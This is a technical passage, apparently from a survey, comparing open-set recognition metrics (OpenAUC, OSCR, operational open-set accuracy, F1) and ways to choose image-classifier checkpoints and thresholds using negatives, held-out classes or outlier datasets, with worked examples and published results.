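The area under the curve, often abbreviated AUOSCR, is the average CCR over all FPRs from 0 to 1. With five unknown samples, each covers a fifth of the horizontal axis, and the curve's height there is the share of known samples that are labelled correctly and score above that unknown. For checkpoint A, the heights are 0, 0.4, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, which average 0.56. For checkpoint B, the height is 0.6 throughout.

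We can also compute this area without drawing a curve. In *OpenAUC*, Wang and colleagues prove that it equals the share of known–unknown pairs in which the known sample gets the right label and scores higher than the unknown one. A meets both conditions in 14 of 25 pairs, and B in 15. They call this share OpenAUC. It is slightly more general than the area under Dhamija and colleagues' curve, because the rejection score need not be the largest class probability.

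The pairwise form also shows what the area is made of. If a is known-class accuracy and AUROC(right) is the AUROC computed on correctly labelled known samples only, then

OpenAUC = a × AUROC(right)

This is 0.8 × 0.70 for A and 0.6 × 1.00 for B. B already separates its correctly labelled samples perfectly from the unknowns, so its area cannot grow unless it labels more samples correctly. Because the area is this product, it is also a better guide than AUROC when a network loses accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the treatment that Zhu and colleagues applied to undo late training reduced accuracy by about a seventh but hardly changed AUROC. If AUROC(right) also stayed the same, the area would have dropped by about a seventh.

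Wang and colleagues designed the metric to meet four requirements. It should (1) measure whether known samples get both the right label and a score on the accepting side, (2) measure whether unknown samples get a score on the rejecting side, (3) not depend on a threshold, and (4) be a single number. The third is needed because the best threshold varies with the share of unknown samples, which nobody knows during training. By their analysis, the OSCR curve fails only the fourth requirement, AUROC fails the first, and F1 fails the second and third.

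They also prove that a high OpenAUC guarantees some rejection. If the system wrongly rejects a share r of the known samples, it must correctly reject at least

1 − (1 − OpenAUC) / r

of the unknown ones. With an OpenAUC of 0.95 and 20% of known samples rejected, the guarantee is 75%. But it is empty whenever r is no larger than 1 − OpenAUC. For checkpoint B it promises nothing until the system rejects more than 40% of the known samples, although B rejects every unknown at exactly that point. Large networks on hard data are in a similar position. An area of 0.78, typical for P3, guarantees nothing until more than 22% of the known images are lost.

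Some evidence suggests that counting the two conditions jointly matters in practice, but it comes from training, not selection. Wang and colleagues trained networks to maximise OpenAUC, using blended features of two known classes in place of unknown samples, and compared them with networks whose training rewarded labelling and ranking separately. The jointly trained networks had higher OpenAUC on all six datasets, by 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points. The largest gain was on TinyImageNet, where the reported spread is about four points. The jointly trained networks also had an advantage because they were scored on the quantity they were trained to maximise.

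### Objections to the area

Bisgin and colleagues reject the area under the curve because some curves stop before they reach low FPRs, and areas under curves of different lengths are not comparable. They also object that an application needs a particular threshold, usually one set by a tolerable FPR, which the area does not provide. They add that many papers report a single OSCR number without explaining how it was computed.

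The first objection is mostly a matter of convention. In the pairwise form, a known sample must score strictly higher than the unknown one, so a tie counts as a failure. If 2% of the unknowns have a score of exactly 1, no known sample can score higher, and the first 0.02 of the axis adds nothing to the area. Giving half credit for ties would raise the area by at most 0.01. That small difference could still change the ranking of similar checkpoints, so a team has to use the same convention for all of them.

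Two years later, van den Bergh and colleagues, whose team overlaps with theirs, adopted the area as one of their two main measures. They define CCR as zero at any FPR that no threshold reaches. They also used the area to choose settings, but not epochs. They picked the best of nine combinations for Objectosphere and the best of 140 for OpenMax on each network.

They note that the area can never exceed known-class accuracy. On P1, they combined five ways of training with five ways of scoring the outputs. All 25 areas fall between 75.6% and 78.2%, because accuracy is between 77.0% and 78.4% and most unknowns are easy to reject. At an FPR of 0.001, the CCRs of the same combinations range from 22.7% to 54.5%, so systems with nearly equal areas can differ by more than a factor of two in CCR under a strict limit.

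On P3, ranking by area puts some systems in the wrong order for use at a low FPR. Objectosphere training with the maximum softmax score has the highest CCR at an FPR of 0.01, 26.6%, but 12 of the other 24 combinations have a larger area than its 78.1%. With cross-entropy training, replacing the maximum softmax score with PostMax, which divides the largest logit by the length of the feature vector, raises the area from 78.1% to 78.9% but lowers the CCR at an FPR of 0.01 from 21.4% to 17.7%.

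Wang and colleagues concede the point for applications such as self-driving cars, which must reject nearly all unknown inputs, and suggest using a partial OpenAUC, the area over a limited range of FPRs. Up to an FPR of 0.2, the average CCR is 0 for checkpoint A and 0.6 for B, a much clearer difference than between their full OpenAUCs of 0.56 and 0.60. They warn that a partial area is harder to optimise in training, but it can still be computed once per epoch.

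When the application's FPR limit is known, CCR at that FPR is a more direct score than even a partial area, which averages over other limits as well. B has a higher average CCR than A over any FPR range that starts at zero, including 0 to 0.5. But a team that can tolerate an FPR of 0.4 would do better with A, which accepts and correctly labels 80% of the known samples at that FPR, compared with 60% for B.

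The objection about thresholds matters less when choosing a checkpoint than when reporting a finished system, because engineers can set the threshold after choosing the network. However, the best network depends on where on the curve it will operate. Bahavan and colleagues, for example, define rejection by an operating threshold but summarise their gains in AUROC, OSCR and accuracy. These scores can show that a training method improves the curve overall, but an engineer would still have to check the part of the curve that the application uses.

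### CCR summed at four false positive rates

Instead of the area under the curve, Bisgin and colleagues add up the CCR at FPRs of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, counting zero for any FPR that no threshold reaches. They used this sum on validation data to choose among 96 combinations of settings for OpenMax, 80 for the Extreme Value Machine and 6 for PROSER, three methods that add rejection to a trained network. They did not use it to choose epochs.

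With only five unknown samples, meeting any of the three low FPR limits means accepting no unknowns, so the sum is 0 + 0 + 0 + 0.8 for checkpoint A and 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 for B. B's lead is so large because low FPRs make up three of the four terms, whereas they contribute almost nothing to the area. The last term is known-class accuracy, which lowers the sum for a network that rejects unknown inputs well but labels known ones badly.

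The published results of Palechor and colleagues allow a test on real checkpoints. Adding up the CCRs of their plain softmax networks on the unknown test images gives:

| Protocol | Early epoch, chosen by γ | Epoch 120 |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 2.14 | 1.63 |
| P2 | 1.21 | 1.32 |
| P3 | 1.58 | 1.32 |

The sum ranks the checkpoints in the same order as γ on P1 and P3. On P2 it ranks epoch 120 higher, whereas γ ranks the worse network higher even when calculated on the real unknowns. The error on P2 therefore came from γ's formula, and the sum avoids it. Three pairs of checkpoints are too few for a strong test, and the sum would have to be computed on negatives during checkpoint selection, which might give a different order.

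Chance can move the sum from one epoch to the next, which is a weakness in a selection rule. The term for an FPR of 0.001 has the same weight as the others but depends on very few images (about eight negatives in P2's validation set).

Scoring an unreachable FPR as zero also makes the sum jump. With 8,200 unknown images, an FPR of 0.01 allows 82 acceptances. If exactly 82 unknowns have a score of 1, a threshold of 1 meets the limit, and the CCR at that threshold may be 0.2. If one more unknown reaches a score of 1, no threshold meets the limit and that term drops to zero. The penalty makes sense for a system that must respect the limit, but a single image can change the sum by 0.2 between neighbouring epochs.

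### Accuracy at one threshold

Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues, in *Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement*, accept three of the four requirements in *OpenAUC* and reverse the remaining one. A useful metric, they argue, should supply a threshold that engineers can apply to new data. Their basic measure is open-set accuracy (OSA):

OSA(θ) = α × CCR(θ) + (1 − α) × (1 − FPR(θ))

The term 1 − FPR is the share of unknown samples that the system rejects, and α is the weight on known samples. If α equals the share of known samples in the data, OSA is the share of all decisions that are correct, where rejecting an unknown sample counts as correct.

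To compute operational open-set accuracy (OOSA), engineers first choose a threshold on validation data that contains known samples and a surrogate set of unknown ones. They try every score that occurs in that data as a threshold and keep the one that gives the highest open-set accuracy (OSA). OOSA is the OSA on the test data at that same threshold.

A team choosing among checkpoints has no test data, so it can only compare each checkpoint's highest validation OSA. This value is slightly optimistic because the team chooses the threshold on the same samples it uses to compute OSA. Choosing the threshold on one half of the validation data and computing OSA on the other half would avoid this, but the estimate would be noisier.

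With α = 0.5, the best threshold for checkpoint A is 0.96. It accepts all four correctly labelled samples and two of the five unknowns, so OSA is (0.8 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.70. The best threshold for B is 0.80, which accepts its three correctly labelled samples and no unknown, for an OSA of (0.6 + 1) / 2 = 0.80. Other weights give:

| Weight on known samples (α) | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
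| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.64 |

A is the better choice when known samples have more than two thirds of the weight, so the choice depends on the expected mixture of inputs. If nine out of ten inputs belong to known classes, B's lower labelling accuracy reduces the score more than A's false acceptances do.

The weight can also include the cost of errors. If accepting an unknown sample does c times as much harm as losing a known one, the right weight is

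α = known share / (known share + c × unknown share)

With 90% known inputs, checkpoint A is better when the two errors are equally harmful, and B is better when a false acceptance is more than 4.5 times as harmful. A team therefore needs at least a rough estimate of the share of known inputs and the relative harm of the two errors to tell which checkpoint is best.

The two papers disagree mainly about whether the share of unknowns can be estimated during training. Wang and colleagues say it is unavailable then, so they want a metric that ignores the threshold. Cruz and colleagues reply that an engineer usually has a rough estimate. Both can be right about different applications. Where no estimate exists, computing OSA for several plausible values of α at least shows whether the choice of checkpoint depends on α.

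### The false positive rate implied by the weight

Choosing α also indirectly determines how many unknown samples the system will accept. Lowering the threshold raises OSA as long as the gain in CCR, multiplied by α, exceeds the rise in FPR, multiplied by 1 − α. For the plain softmax network from epoch 15 on P3, moving from an FPR of 0.01 to 0.1 (9 points) raises CCR from 23.9% to 50.9% (27 points). OSA is therefore higher at the looser threshold unless α is below 0.25, which gives unknown samples more than three quarters of the weight.

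Equal-weight OSA and the summed CCR can favor different checkpoints of this network. Among the published points, both epochs reach their highest equal-weight OSA at an FPR of 0.1, with 0.70 for epoch 15 and 0.72 for epoch 120. The summed CCR is higher for epoch 15 because only that checkpoint has usable thresholds at FPRs of 0.01 and below. Both scores are valid, but OSA does not increase when a checkpoint can also meet a stricter FPR limit.

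Researchers disagree on whether strict limits on false positives are common. Bisgin and colleagues (2024) write that most applications require very few false positives, while Cruz and colleagues (2024) write that most are not security-sensitive and do not need a very low false positive rate. Manuel Günther co-authored both papers. Neither paper surveys applications, so a team has to decide whether its own application needs a strict limit.

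### When rejecting everything scores well

OSA can be misleading when unknown samples outnumber known ones. A system that rejects every input has a CCR of 0 and an FPR of 0, so its OSA is 1 − α. In the table above, A's value of 0.90 at α = 0.10 comes from a threshold that rejects every input.

The problem affects published results. In one test, Cruz and colleagues used 10,000 known images and 50,000 unknown ones. They say that α reflected the numbers of known and unknown samples in most of their experiments. If it did here, rejecting every image would score 0.833, which is higher than the 0.818 scored by the best method they tested. They had fitted the thresholds on nearly equal numbers of known and surrogate images, so the thresholds suited a mixture in which known images were much more common than in this test. The score still ranks the methods, but it is easy to misread as a high success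 rate.

On P2, van den Bergh and colleagues set α by the test counts of 1,500 known and 2,750 unknown images, which they describe as weighting the two kinds of sample equally. Each image counts equally, but the unknown images together have 65% of the weight. Their results with the maximum softmax score include a striking disagreement:

| Training on P2 | Area | CCR at FPR 0.01 | CCR at FPR 0.1 | Accuracy | OOSA |
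|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, no negatives | 64.9% | 21.8% | 50.5% | 74.0% | 76.4% |
| Extra class for negatives | 68.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% | 76.9% | 65.2% |

The network with the extra class is better on every measure except OOSA, where it scores 11 points lower than the other network and barely above the 64.7% that comes from rejecting every input. The loss must come from the threshold, which did not carry over from the validation data to the unknown images, rather than from the network itself. At a threshold with an FPR of 0.1, its OSA would be about 78%, against 76% for the other network.

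OOSA thus measures a network and a threshold together, as a user of the finished system experiences them. The area under the trade-off curve would not reveal a poor threshold. But OOSA can mislead when choosing a checkpoint, because a low score may call for a better threshold rather than a different epoch. Also computing CCR at a fixed FPR helps separate the two causes.

### Harmonic means and F1

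An arithmetic mean lets a high value on one side make up for a low one on the other, which is why rejecting everything can score well. The H-score uses the harmonic mean instead. With CCR and the rejection rate R = 1 − FPR at the chosen threshold, it is

H = 2 × CCR × R / (CCR + R)

The harmonic mean H is zero if either rate is zero. Suppose one checkpoint has a CCR of 0.95 and rejects 45% of the unknowns, while another has 0.68 for both rates. The first has the higher arithmetic mean (0.70 versus 0.68), but the second has the higher harmonic mean (0.68 versus 0.61).

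The harmonic mean of γ+ and γ− would also fix one fault of γ. On P2, the plain softmax network from epoch 120 had a lower γ on unknowns than a network that gives all classes equal outputs, but its harmonic mean is much higher, at 0.45 compared with 0.06. The harmonic mean would not have changed the choice between the two trained checkpoints, though. Epoch 39 has a harmonic mean of 0.56, even though it is worse than epoch 120 at most thresholds. Its γ+ and γ− are closer together, which raises the harmonic mean even if the scores of known and unknown images overlap no less.

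How much balance matters is also a value judgement. If unknown inputs are rare and harmless, the checkpoint that scores 0.95 on known inputs and 0.45 on unknown ones may be the right choice. The plain H-score has no parameter for expressing this preference, but OSA has α.

F1 is itself a harmonic mean, of precision (the share of accepted samples that belong to the assigned class) and recall (the share of known samples that the system accepts and labels correctly). With one threshold for all classes and all known classes pooled, it becomes

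F1 = 2 × correct and accepted / (all accepted + all known)

At a threshold of 0.96, checkpoint A accepts six samples, four of them correctly, so its F1 is 8/11, or 0.73. At 0.80, checkpoint B accepts three, all correctly, so its F1 is 6/8, or 0.75. Each checkpoint uses one threshold for all classes, rather than the separate threshold for each class that Palechor and colleagues criticise.

F1 counts unknown samples only when they are accepted, so it depends on how many happen to be in the validation set. With four unknown samples for every five known ones and the same acceptance rates, A's F1 would rise to 0.755 and overtake B's, as it does once known samples exceed about 55% of the data. OSA with α set by the same counts would still favour B, because known samples would make up only 56% of the data and A scores higher on OSA only above 67%. Engineers can set α to the mixture they expect in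 use, but to match that mixture with F1 they have to resample the validation data or reweight the counts.

Wang and colleagues examined how F1 and normalized accuracy change with the threshold in a network trained with the improved recipe of Vaze and colleagues. Both metrics dropped quickly as the network rejected more unknown samples. On TinyImageNet, normalized accuracy was highest at a threshold that rejected very few unknown samples. A team that tunes the threshold for such a score at every epoch may therefore compare its checkpoints at thresholds where they reject almost nothing.

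### Classes that the averages hide

All of these scores either pool the known samples or average over the known classes with equal weight. Suppose two checkpoints have the same FPR on a problem with ten known classes of equal size. One has a CCR of 90% in every class. The other has 97% in nine classes and 40% in the tenth, for an average of 91.3%. Every score that rises with CCR ranks the second checkpoint higher, although it misclassifies or rejects 60% of the samples in the tenth class.

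The test on handwritten digits by van den Bergh and colleagues, in which some of the letters used as negatives resembled a 1, gives a real case. The ranges below show the CCR at the fitted threshold over five ways of scoring the outputs:

| Training | Digit 1 | Digit 9 | Other digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, no negatives | 94.1–97.6% | 89.5–91.9% | 86.7–97.9% |
| Extra class for negatives | 67.0–94.8% | 92.4–95.6% | 95.2–99.5% |
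| Outlier Exposure | 65.7–86.6% | 94.2–97.2% | 96.7–99.8% |

Training with letters improved results on most digits but worsened them on 1s. The study's text attributes the imbalance to methods that shrink the features of negatives, and gives a range of 83.8% to 98% for the other methods. But its table shows that the extra-class network, which the study recommends, also fell to 67.0% on 1s under one scoring method.

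On P3 the effect is harder to see by eye because there are 151 classes. For the two methods that shrink features, the average length of a class's feature vectors explained up to 38% of the variation in CCR across classes. A selection rule based only on overall CCR cannot penalise a checkpoint for these differences between classes.

A team can guard against this by computing each class's CCR at the threshold being considered and checking the lowest values. The lowest value is too noisy to select by. P2 has about 240 validation images per known class, so at a CCR of 70% the standard error is about three points per class, and the lowest of 30 such figures will often be low by chance. It is safer to rank the checkpoints by one of the overall scores and then discard any in which a class's CCR has dropped by much more than chance would explain.

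## Whether validation negatives stand in for the unknowns met later

A validation score that measures rejection needs samples to reject, and during training engineers have only negatives for this. The unknowns that arrive in use come from other classes. Choosing a checkpoint by how well it rejects negatives therefore works only if the same checkpoint also rejects unknowns well.

### The gap between negatives and unknowns

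Bisgin and colleagues tested every network on negative test images and on unknown ones. The next table gives the AUROC for each, in that order, using the maximum softmax score.

| Training | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.781 → 0.881 | 0.702 → 0.773 | 0.736 → 0.801 |
| Background class | 0.957 → 0.888 | 0.865 → 0.762 | 0.839 → 0.810 |
| Entropic | 0.993 → 0.966 | 0.918 → 0.818 | 0.912 → 0.834 |

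With entropic training, the AUROC drops by 0.03 on P1, 0.10 on P2 and 0.08 on P3. The drop is clearer in CCR, which at an FPR of 0.01 falls from 60.5% to 40.8% on P1, from 36.4% to 23.1% on P2 and from 38.3% to 29.4% on P3.

The plain softmax networks, which saw no negative images in training, help explain the gap. They reject negatives less well than unknowns in all three protocols, so the negatives are not inherently easy to reject. The other networks reject them well because they have learned those classes. The test negatives are new photographs, but each of their classes supplied about a thousand training images. Learning to reject one of these classes, such as a breed of hunting dog, may not help a network reject an unknown class such as zebras.

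Validation negatives have the same weakness, since they also share their classes with the training negatives. Comparing plain softmax with entropic training in the table gives a rough estimate of how much this inflates the score. On P2, the AUROC on negatives is 0.07 lower than on unknowns for plain softmax and 0.10 higher for entropic training, a difference of 0.17. The difference is 0.13 on P1 and 0.14 on P3.

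The inflation also exaggerates the benefit of training with negatives. Entropic training improves AUROC over plain softmax by 0.18 to 0.22 when measured on negatives, but by 0.03 to 0.09 on unknowns.

The inflation probably grows as the network learns the negative classes, which would favour late checkpoints. If it were the same at every epoch, it would not affect the choice of a checkpoint within one run. Bisgin and colleagues evaluated only epoch 120, so we cannot tell from their results whether the inflation grows.

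### Choices that reverse

On P2, negatives and unknowns lead to opposite choices between background-class training and plain softmax:

| P2, maximum softmax score | Background class | Plain softmax |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC on negatives | 0.865 | 0.702 |
| CCR at FPR 0.1 on negatives | 46.8% | 33.9% |
| AUROC on unknowns | 0.762 | 0.773 |
| CCR at FPR 0.1 on unknowns | 39.7% | 44.0% |
| Known-class accuracy | 65.6% | 68.3% |

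A team that had negatives but no unknowns for validation would choose the background-class network by a wide margin. When tested on unknowns, that network has a slightly lower AUROC than the alternative, and at an FPR of 0.1 it correctly labels and accepts about 65 fewer of the 1,500 known images. In this case, even choosing by known-class accuracy, which ignores rejection, would have led to the better network.

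The reversal may depend on the training recipe. When van den Bergh and colleagues trained both kinds of network on P2 with a different optimiser and a falling learning rate, the network with an extra class had both higher accuracy and a higher AUROC on unknowns (0.845 against 0.801). Bisgin and colleagues had also down-weighted the negatives, which van den Bergh and colleagues do not describe doing.

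The problem extends beyond one pair of networks. Bisgin and colleagues combined three training methods with five ways of scoring the outputs. The 15 combinations' AUROC rankings on negatives and on unknowns have a Spearman correlation of 0.46 on P1, 0.29 on P2 and 0.23 on P3. The best combination on P2's unknowns, plain softmax training scored by the largest logit, ranks 13th on the negatives.

The low value for P3 is surprising because its negatives and unknowns come from the same families of classes. Familiarity with the training negatives cannot fully explain it, because a mismatch also appears in the plain softmax network, which was trained without negatives. On P3, replacing that network's maximum softmax score with its largest logit lowers the AUROC on negatives from 0.736 to 0.720 but raises it on unknowns from 0.801 to 0.836. Neither score has any settings to tune. The reversal does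 not appear in the CCR at an FPR of 0.1, where the softmax score gives the higher value on both negatives and unknowns.

### Settings and thresholds that did not carry over

Engineers also use negatives to tune methods that process the outputs of a trained network. One such method, the Extreme Value Machine (EVM), measures the distances from the deep features of each known training image to those of images in other known classes. It fits a probability distribution to the smallest distances and uses that distribution to estimate whether a new image belongs to a class. Bisgin and colleagues used known and negative validation images to tune the number of distances and a factor that rescales them.

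On P1, with the entropic network and an FPR of 0.01, the results were:

| Method | CCR on negatives | CCR on unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax score | 60.5% | 40.8% |
| OpenMax | 62.7% | 58.6% |
| EVM | 17.6% | 3.1% |

Bisgin and colleagues think that EVM settings optimised on negatives are "likely to translate badly" to unknowns, especially on P1, where negatives and unknowns differ most. They tuned OpenMax on the same negatives, and it lost only four points. They suggest that OpenMax transfers better because it models distances within a class, which do not depend on other classes.

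They did not test this explanation by tuning EVM on other negatives. The explanation is also incomplete, because EVM was already far behind on the negatives it was tuned for. On P3, where negatives and unknowns are related, EVM did not improve on the softmax score either. Poor transfer may have made the result worse, but EVM seems to have worked poorly with this network anyway.

Thresholds can fail in the same way, as they did on P2 for the extra-class network of van den Bergh and colleagues. With the maximum softmax score, that network also had lower operational open-set accuracy (OOSA) than plain softmax on P1 (79.0% against 83.7%) and P3 (70.7% against 78.2%), even though its AUROC was higher on P1 and nearly the same on P3.

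A likely reason is that a network trained on the negative classes gives very low scores to the validation negatives, so a low threshold appears to be enough, but unknown images score higher and pass the threshold. With OpenMax instead of the softmax score, the extra-class network was ahead on P1 and P2 and less than a point behind on P3.

### Holding out whole classes

If familiarity inflates the validation score, engineers can reserve some classes for validation and keep them out of training. Mao, Yao and Luo (2018), in *Distribution Networks for Open Set Learning*, chose their epoch this way. Their network reduces each image to a short list of features and models each class as a cluster with a Gaussian distribution. After each of 50 epochs, they computed an F1 score for every class in the validation set, including a class absent from training, and kept the epoch with the highest weighted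 sum:

D = λ₁F₁ + λ₂F₂ + … + λ_K F_K

Here F is the F1 score of a class, λ is its weight and K is the total number of validation classes. A larger weight on the held-out class favours networks that separate new classes well. Each class has its own threshold, chosen to maximise F1, so the metric has the faults that Palechor and colleagues found in macro-F1.

In the main test on handwritten digits, the known classes were 0 to 6. The digit 7 appeared only in validation and testing, and 8 and 9 only in testing. In the setting with the best average, the F1 on the test images was 0.768 for 7s, 0.597 for 8s and 0.756 for 9s. The 9s scored higher than the 7s in five of the six settings, so the class used for selection had no consistent advantage over one that was entirely new.

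However, these F1 scores measure both rejection and how well the system groups the images of each new class under one new label. On small colour photographs, with horses as the held-out class, one network scored 0.378 for horses, 0.457 for ships and 0.123 for trucks. Scores differ so much between new classes that a single held-out class is a poor guide to the rest. Mao and colleagues say that other divisions of the classes gave similar results, but they give no figures and do not compare their rule with any other way of choosing an epoch.

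If 10 of P2's 31 negative classes were reserved for validation, methods that train with negatives would have only 21 to train on. A small-scale test by van den Bergh and colleagues suggests that the number of negative training classes can matter. They used four known classes from CIFAR-10 and either 10 or 50 negative classes from CIFAR-100. The extra-class network beat plain softmax by 3.3 points in area under the OSCR curve with 10 negative classes and by 5.9 with 50. The number of unknown classes also changed, so the extra negatives may not account for the whole difference.

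Holding out classes also doesn't make them similar to the unknowns. Plain softmax networks aren't trained on the validation negatives, yet on P2 their AUROC is 0.07 lower on these negatives than on the unknowns. A team can rely less on one choice of classes by holding out different groups in turn, but each group requires another training run.

### A separate dataset of outliers

For validation, Cruz and colleagues used 9,800 images from a separate collection, 21K-P Hard, as surrogate unknowns. Its classes are close to the 1,000 ImageNet classes the networks were trained to recognize. They used these images to choose thresholds for networks that others had already trained, so their results concern the choice of threshold rather than the choice of epoch.

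A repeat of the test used 21K-P Easy, a set of more distant classes, as the surrogate. PostMax, the paper's own rejection score, still beat the maximum softmax score on the six other test datasets. On 21K-P Hard it did worse, with an OOSA of 0.634 against 0.673 on one network and 0.647 against 0.672 on the other. Yet its AUROC on the same images was higher on both networks (0.77 against 0.73, and 0.76 against 0.74). PostMax still ranked the images better overall, so its lower OOSA probably came from the threshold chosen on easy outliers.

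Cruz and colleagues' tables do not establish their claim that harder surrogate unknowns generally lead to better performance. On the six datasets that appear in both tests, PostMax scored higher with the easy surrogate in 11 of 12 comparisons, but the known test images also differed between the tests.

The main advantage of a separate dataset is that it leaves all the negative classes free for training. But someone has to collect it and check it for images of the known classes. Suppose 200 of 1,000 validation outliers show known objects, and the network treats them like any other known images. An FPR limit of 0.01 allows only ten acceptances, so the threshold must reject at least 190 of the 200, and therefore about 95% of the genuine known images too. Even a perfect network would have a CCR of about 5%, and a selection rule based on that CCR would mostly favor checkpoints that reject known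 objects.

*COSTARR* (2025) introduces a rejection score that combines a network's deep features with the same features weighted by the last layer. For its own validation, it uses a subset of Open Images, another large photograph collection, as surrogate unknowns. For comparison with earlier work, it also reports results with the ImageNetV2 and 21K-P Hard validation of Cruz and colleagues, which it calls "contaminated" because supposedly unknown images overlap with the known classes.

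Changing the surrogate did not change which method came first. With the contaminated validation data, COSTARR had the highest OOSA in all 20 combinations of five networks and four test datasets. ViT-H is described as an exception in the text, but COSTARR is also first there in the published values. On test datasets without heavy contamination, its lead over each of the five other methods was statistically significant with either surrogate.

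The order of the other methods was less stable. On a ResNet-50 with iNaturalist images as unknowns, PostMax had a higher AUROC than the maximum softmax score (0.882 against 0.848). But its OOSA was much lower (0.571 against 0.702) at the threshold chosen on the contaminated validation data. This again suggests a poor threshold, though contamination may not be the only cause, because 21K-P Hard is also a difficult set.

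Contaminated test data made a larger difference. The main comparison excluded four datasets because more than 20% of their images overlapped with known classes. On these datasets, COSTARR came first in only 6 of 20 cases, PostMax in 8, and the maximum softmax score in 5. For Places and SUN, two of the four, *COSTARR* examines the images that its method accepted and PostMax rejected. All of those from Places and nearly all of those from SUN resembled ImageNet training images of the predicted class, so accepting them was arguably correct. However, this inspection covers only images that counted against COSTARR, and a fair audit would also have checked PostMax's errors.

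### Generated negatives

When no suitable outliers exist, engineers can make them from known images. PROSER, one of the methods in the comparison by Bisgin and colleagues, takes the intermediate features of two training images from different classes and blends them:

blend = β × (features of image 1) + (1 − β) × (features of image 2)

The weight β is a random number between 0 and 1. PROSER treats the blends as negatives and continues training the network with one or more extra outputs for them.

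When Bisgin and colleagues started from plain softmax networks, PROSER had mixed results on unknowns. It raised the AUROC on P2 from 0.773 to 0.798 but lowered it on P3 from 0.801 to 0.795. At an FPR of 0.01, PROSER had a usable threshold on P3, with a CCR of 24.6%, but the softmax score did not. On P1, only the softmax score had one, with a CCR of 31.9%.

These results concern only training. Bisgin and colleagues still used real negatives to choose the number of extra outputs and did not select checkpoints with blends. Blends require no data collection, but the extra training takes time. They also lie between known classes, whereas an unknown object may have features that no known class shares. If the same generator supplies both training and validation negatives, the network can learn to recognize that generator's outputs, just as it does with real negative classes.

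### Known samples alone

Validation without negatives avoids these problems but does not measure rejection directly. For example, it would not have shown the decline after epoch 60 that Zhu and colleagues found.

Van den Bergh and colleagues used confidence on known samples to decide when to stop training plain softmax and ARPL networks early, and these networks were competitive. On P2, ARPL had the highest OOSA of all 25 combinations, 80.5%, when paired with GHOST, which scores an image by how far its features depart from the usual features of its predicted class. The best combination with an extra class for negatives reached 79.7%. Selecting on known samples evidently did not prevent good rejection in these runs. But van den Bergh and colleagues did not compare checkpoints from the same run, so another rule might have found a better one. They also chose the thresholds on data that included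 negatives.

### Magnitude collapse

Training with negatives can also make a classifier worse on the known classes. Van den Bergh and colleagues found one example, magnitude collapse, in which feature vectors shrink.

Outlier Exposure, which is nearly the same as entropic training, trains the network to give all known classes equal probability on every negative. The simplest way to do this is to produce a feature vector of length zero, which makes all the logits equal. Objectosphere adds a penalty on the squared length of the vectors for negatives, and another for known images whose vectors are too short. If a negative class looks like a known class, the network cannot easily shorten the vectors of one without shortening those of the other. The features of the known class then move towards zero, where they overlap with those of negatives, unknowns and other known classes.

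An extra class for negatives creates the opposite incentive. The network must now be confident about negatives as well, and long feature vectors make that easier. Van den Bergh and colleagues show that an output's probability exceeds 1 − ε whenever

length > [log((1 − ε)/ε) + log(C − 1)] / δ

where C is the number of outputs and δ is the gap between the two highest logits per unit of feature length. With 11 outputs and ε = 0.01, the numerator is 4.6 + 2.3 = 6.9. If δ is 0.5, any length above 13.8 gives a probability above 0.99. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so it explains why training favours long vectors without proving that collapse cannot occur.

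Van den Bergh and colleagues tested digit classifiers on EMNIST, with the letters a to m as negatives and n to z as unknowns. Among the negatives, i and l can look like a 1, and g can look like a 9. Outlier Exposure and Objectosphere shrank the features of both digits but lowered the CCR only on 1s, to as little as 58.1%. On 9s, these networks had a CCR of 93.6% to 97.2%, compared with 89.5% to 91.9% for plain softmax.

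Van den Bergh and colleagues conclude that combining similar negatives with shrinking features "ruins classification of visually similar known classes", but their figures support this for only one of the two digits.

The problem is hard to see on the usual small benchmarks. The next table gives the area under the OSCR curve for the CIFAR test with 50 negative classes and for P3. PostMax is sensitive to feature length because it divides the largest logit by that length.

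| Training | CIFAR, softmax score | P3, softmax score | P3, PostMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 90.4% | 78.1% | 78.9% |
| Extra class | 96.3% | 77.8% | 79.7% |
| Outlier Exposure | 96.2% | 77.7% | 77.0% |
| Objectosphere | 96.2% | 78.1% | 76.9% |

On CIFAR, all three methods that train with negatives gain nearly six points over plain softmax. On P3, that gain disappears with the softmax score, and with PostMax the two methods that shrink features fall about two points below plain softmax. A team choosing a training method from the CIFAR results could not have predicted this.

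The cause of Outlier Exposure's poor large-scale results is disputed. According to van den Bergh and colleagues, Wang, Vaze and Han attribute them to the data, because the negatives resemble the unknowns too little or the known classes resemble them too much. Van den Bergh and colleagues reply that the extra-class network was trained on the same data without the same drop in performance, so the training objective must matter too. The P3 results support them when PostMax is used, but with the softmax score the extra-class network also falls slightly below plain softmax.

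They also conclude that small-scale tests do not predict large-scale performance. Their EMNIST experiment suggests a narrower conclusion, since collapse occurred with only ten known classes once some negatives resembled those classes. Similarity between known and negative classes seems to matter more than benchmark size, so a small test with deliberately similar negatives could give an early warning of collapse.

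### Selecting on the test data

Validating on the test unknowns is the surest way to make validation samples match them, but it turns their classes into negatives. The reported result then no longer shows how the system handles classes that played no part in its design.

Chance also inflates the selected checkpoint's measured CCR. If 120 equally good checkpoints have measured CCRs that vary independently with a standard error of one percentage point, the highest will be about 2.5 points above the true value on average. Real checkpoints share most of their errors, so the bias is usually smaller, but it does not disappear.

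In their digit experiment, Mao and colleagues chose the epoch on validation data but used test results to select the scores they quote for their method. They write that it can achieve an F1 of 0.768 on 7s, 0.691 on 8s and 0.803 on 9s. Each figure is the best test result for that digit, and each comes from a network with different settings. The three average 0.754, but no single network averaged more than 0.707. An engineer can deploy only one of these networks and would have to choose it without the test results.
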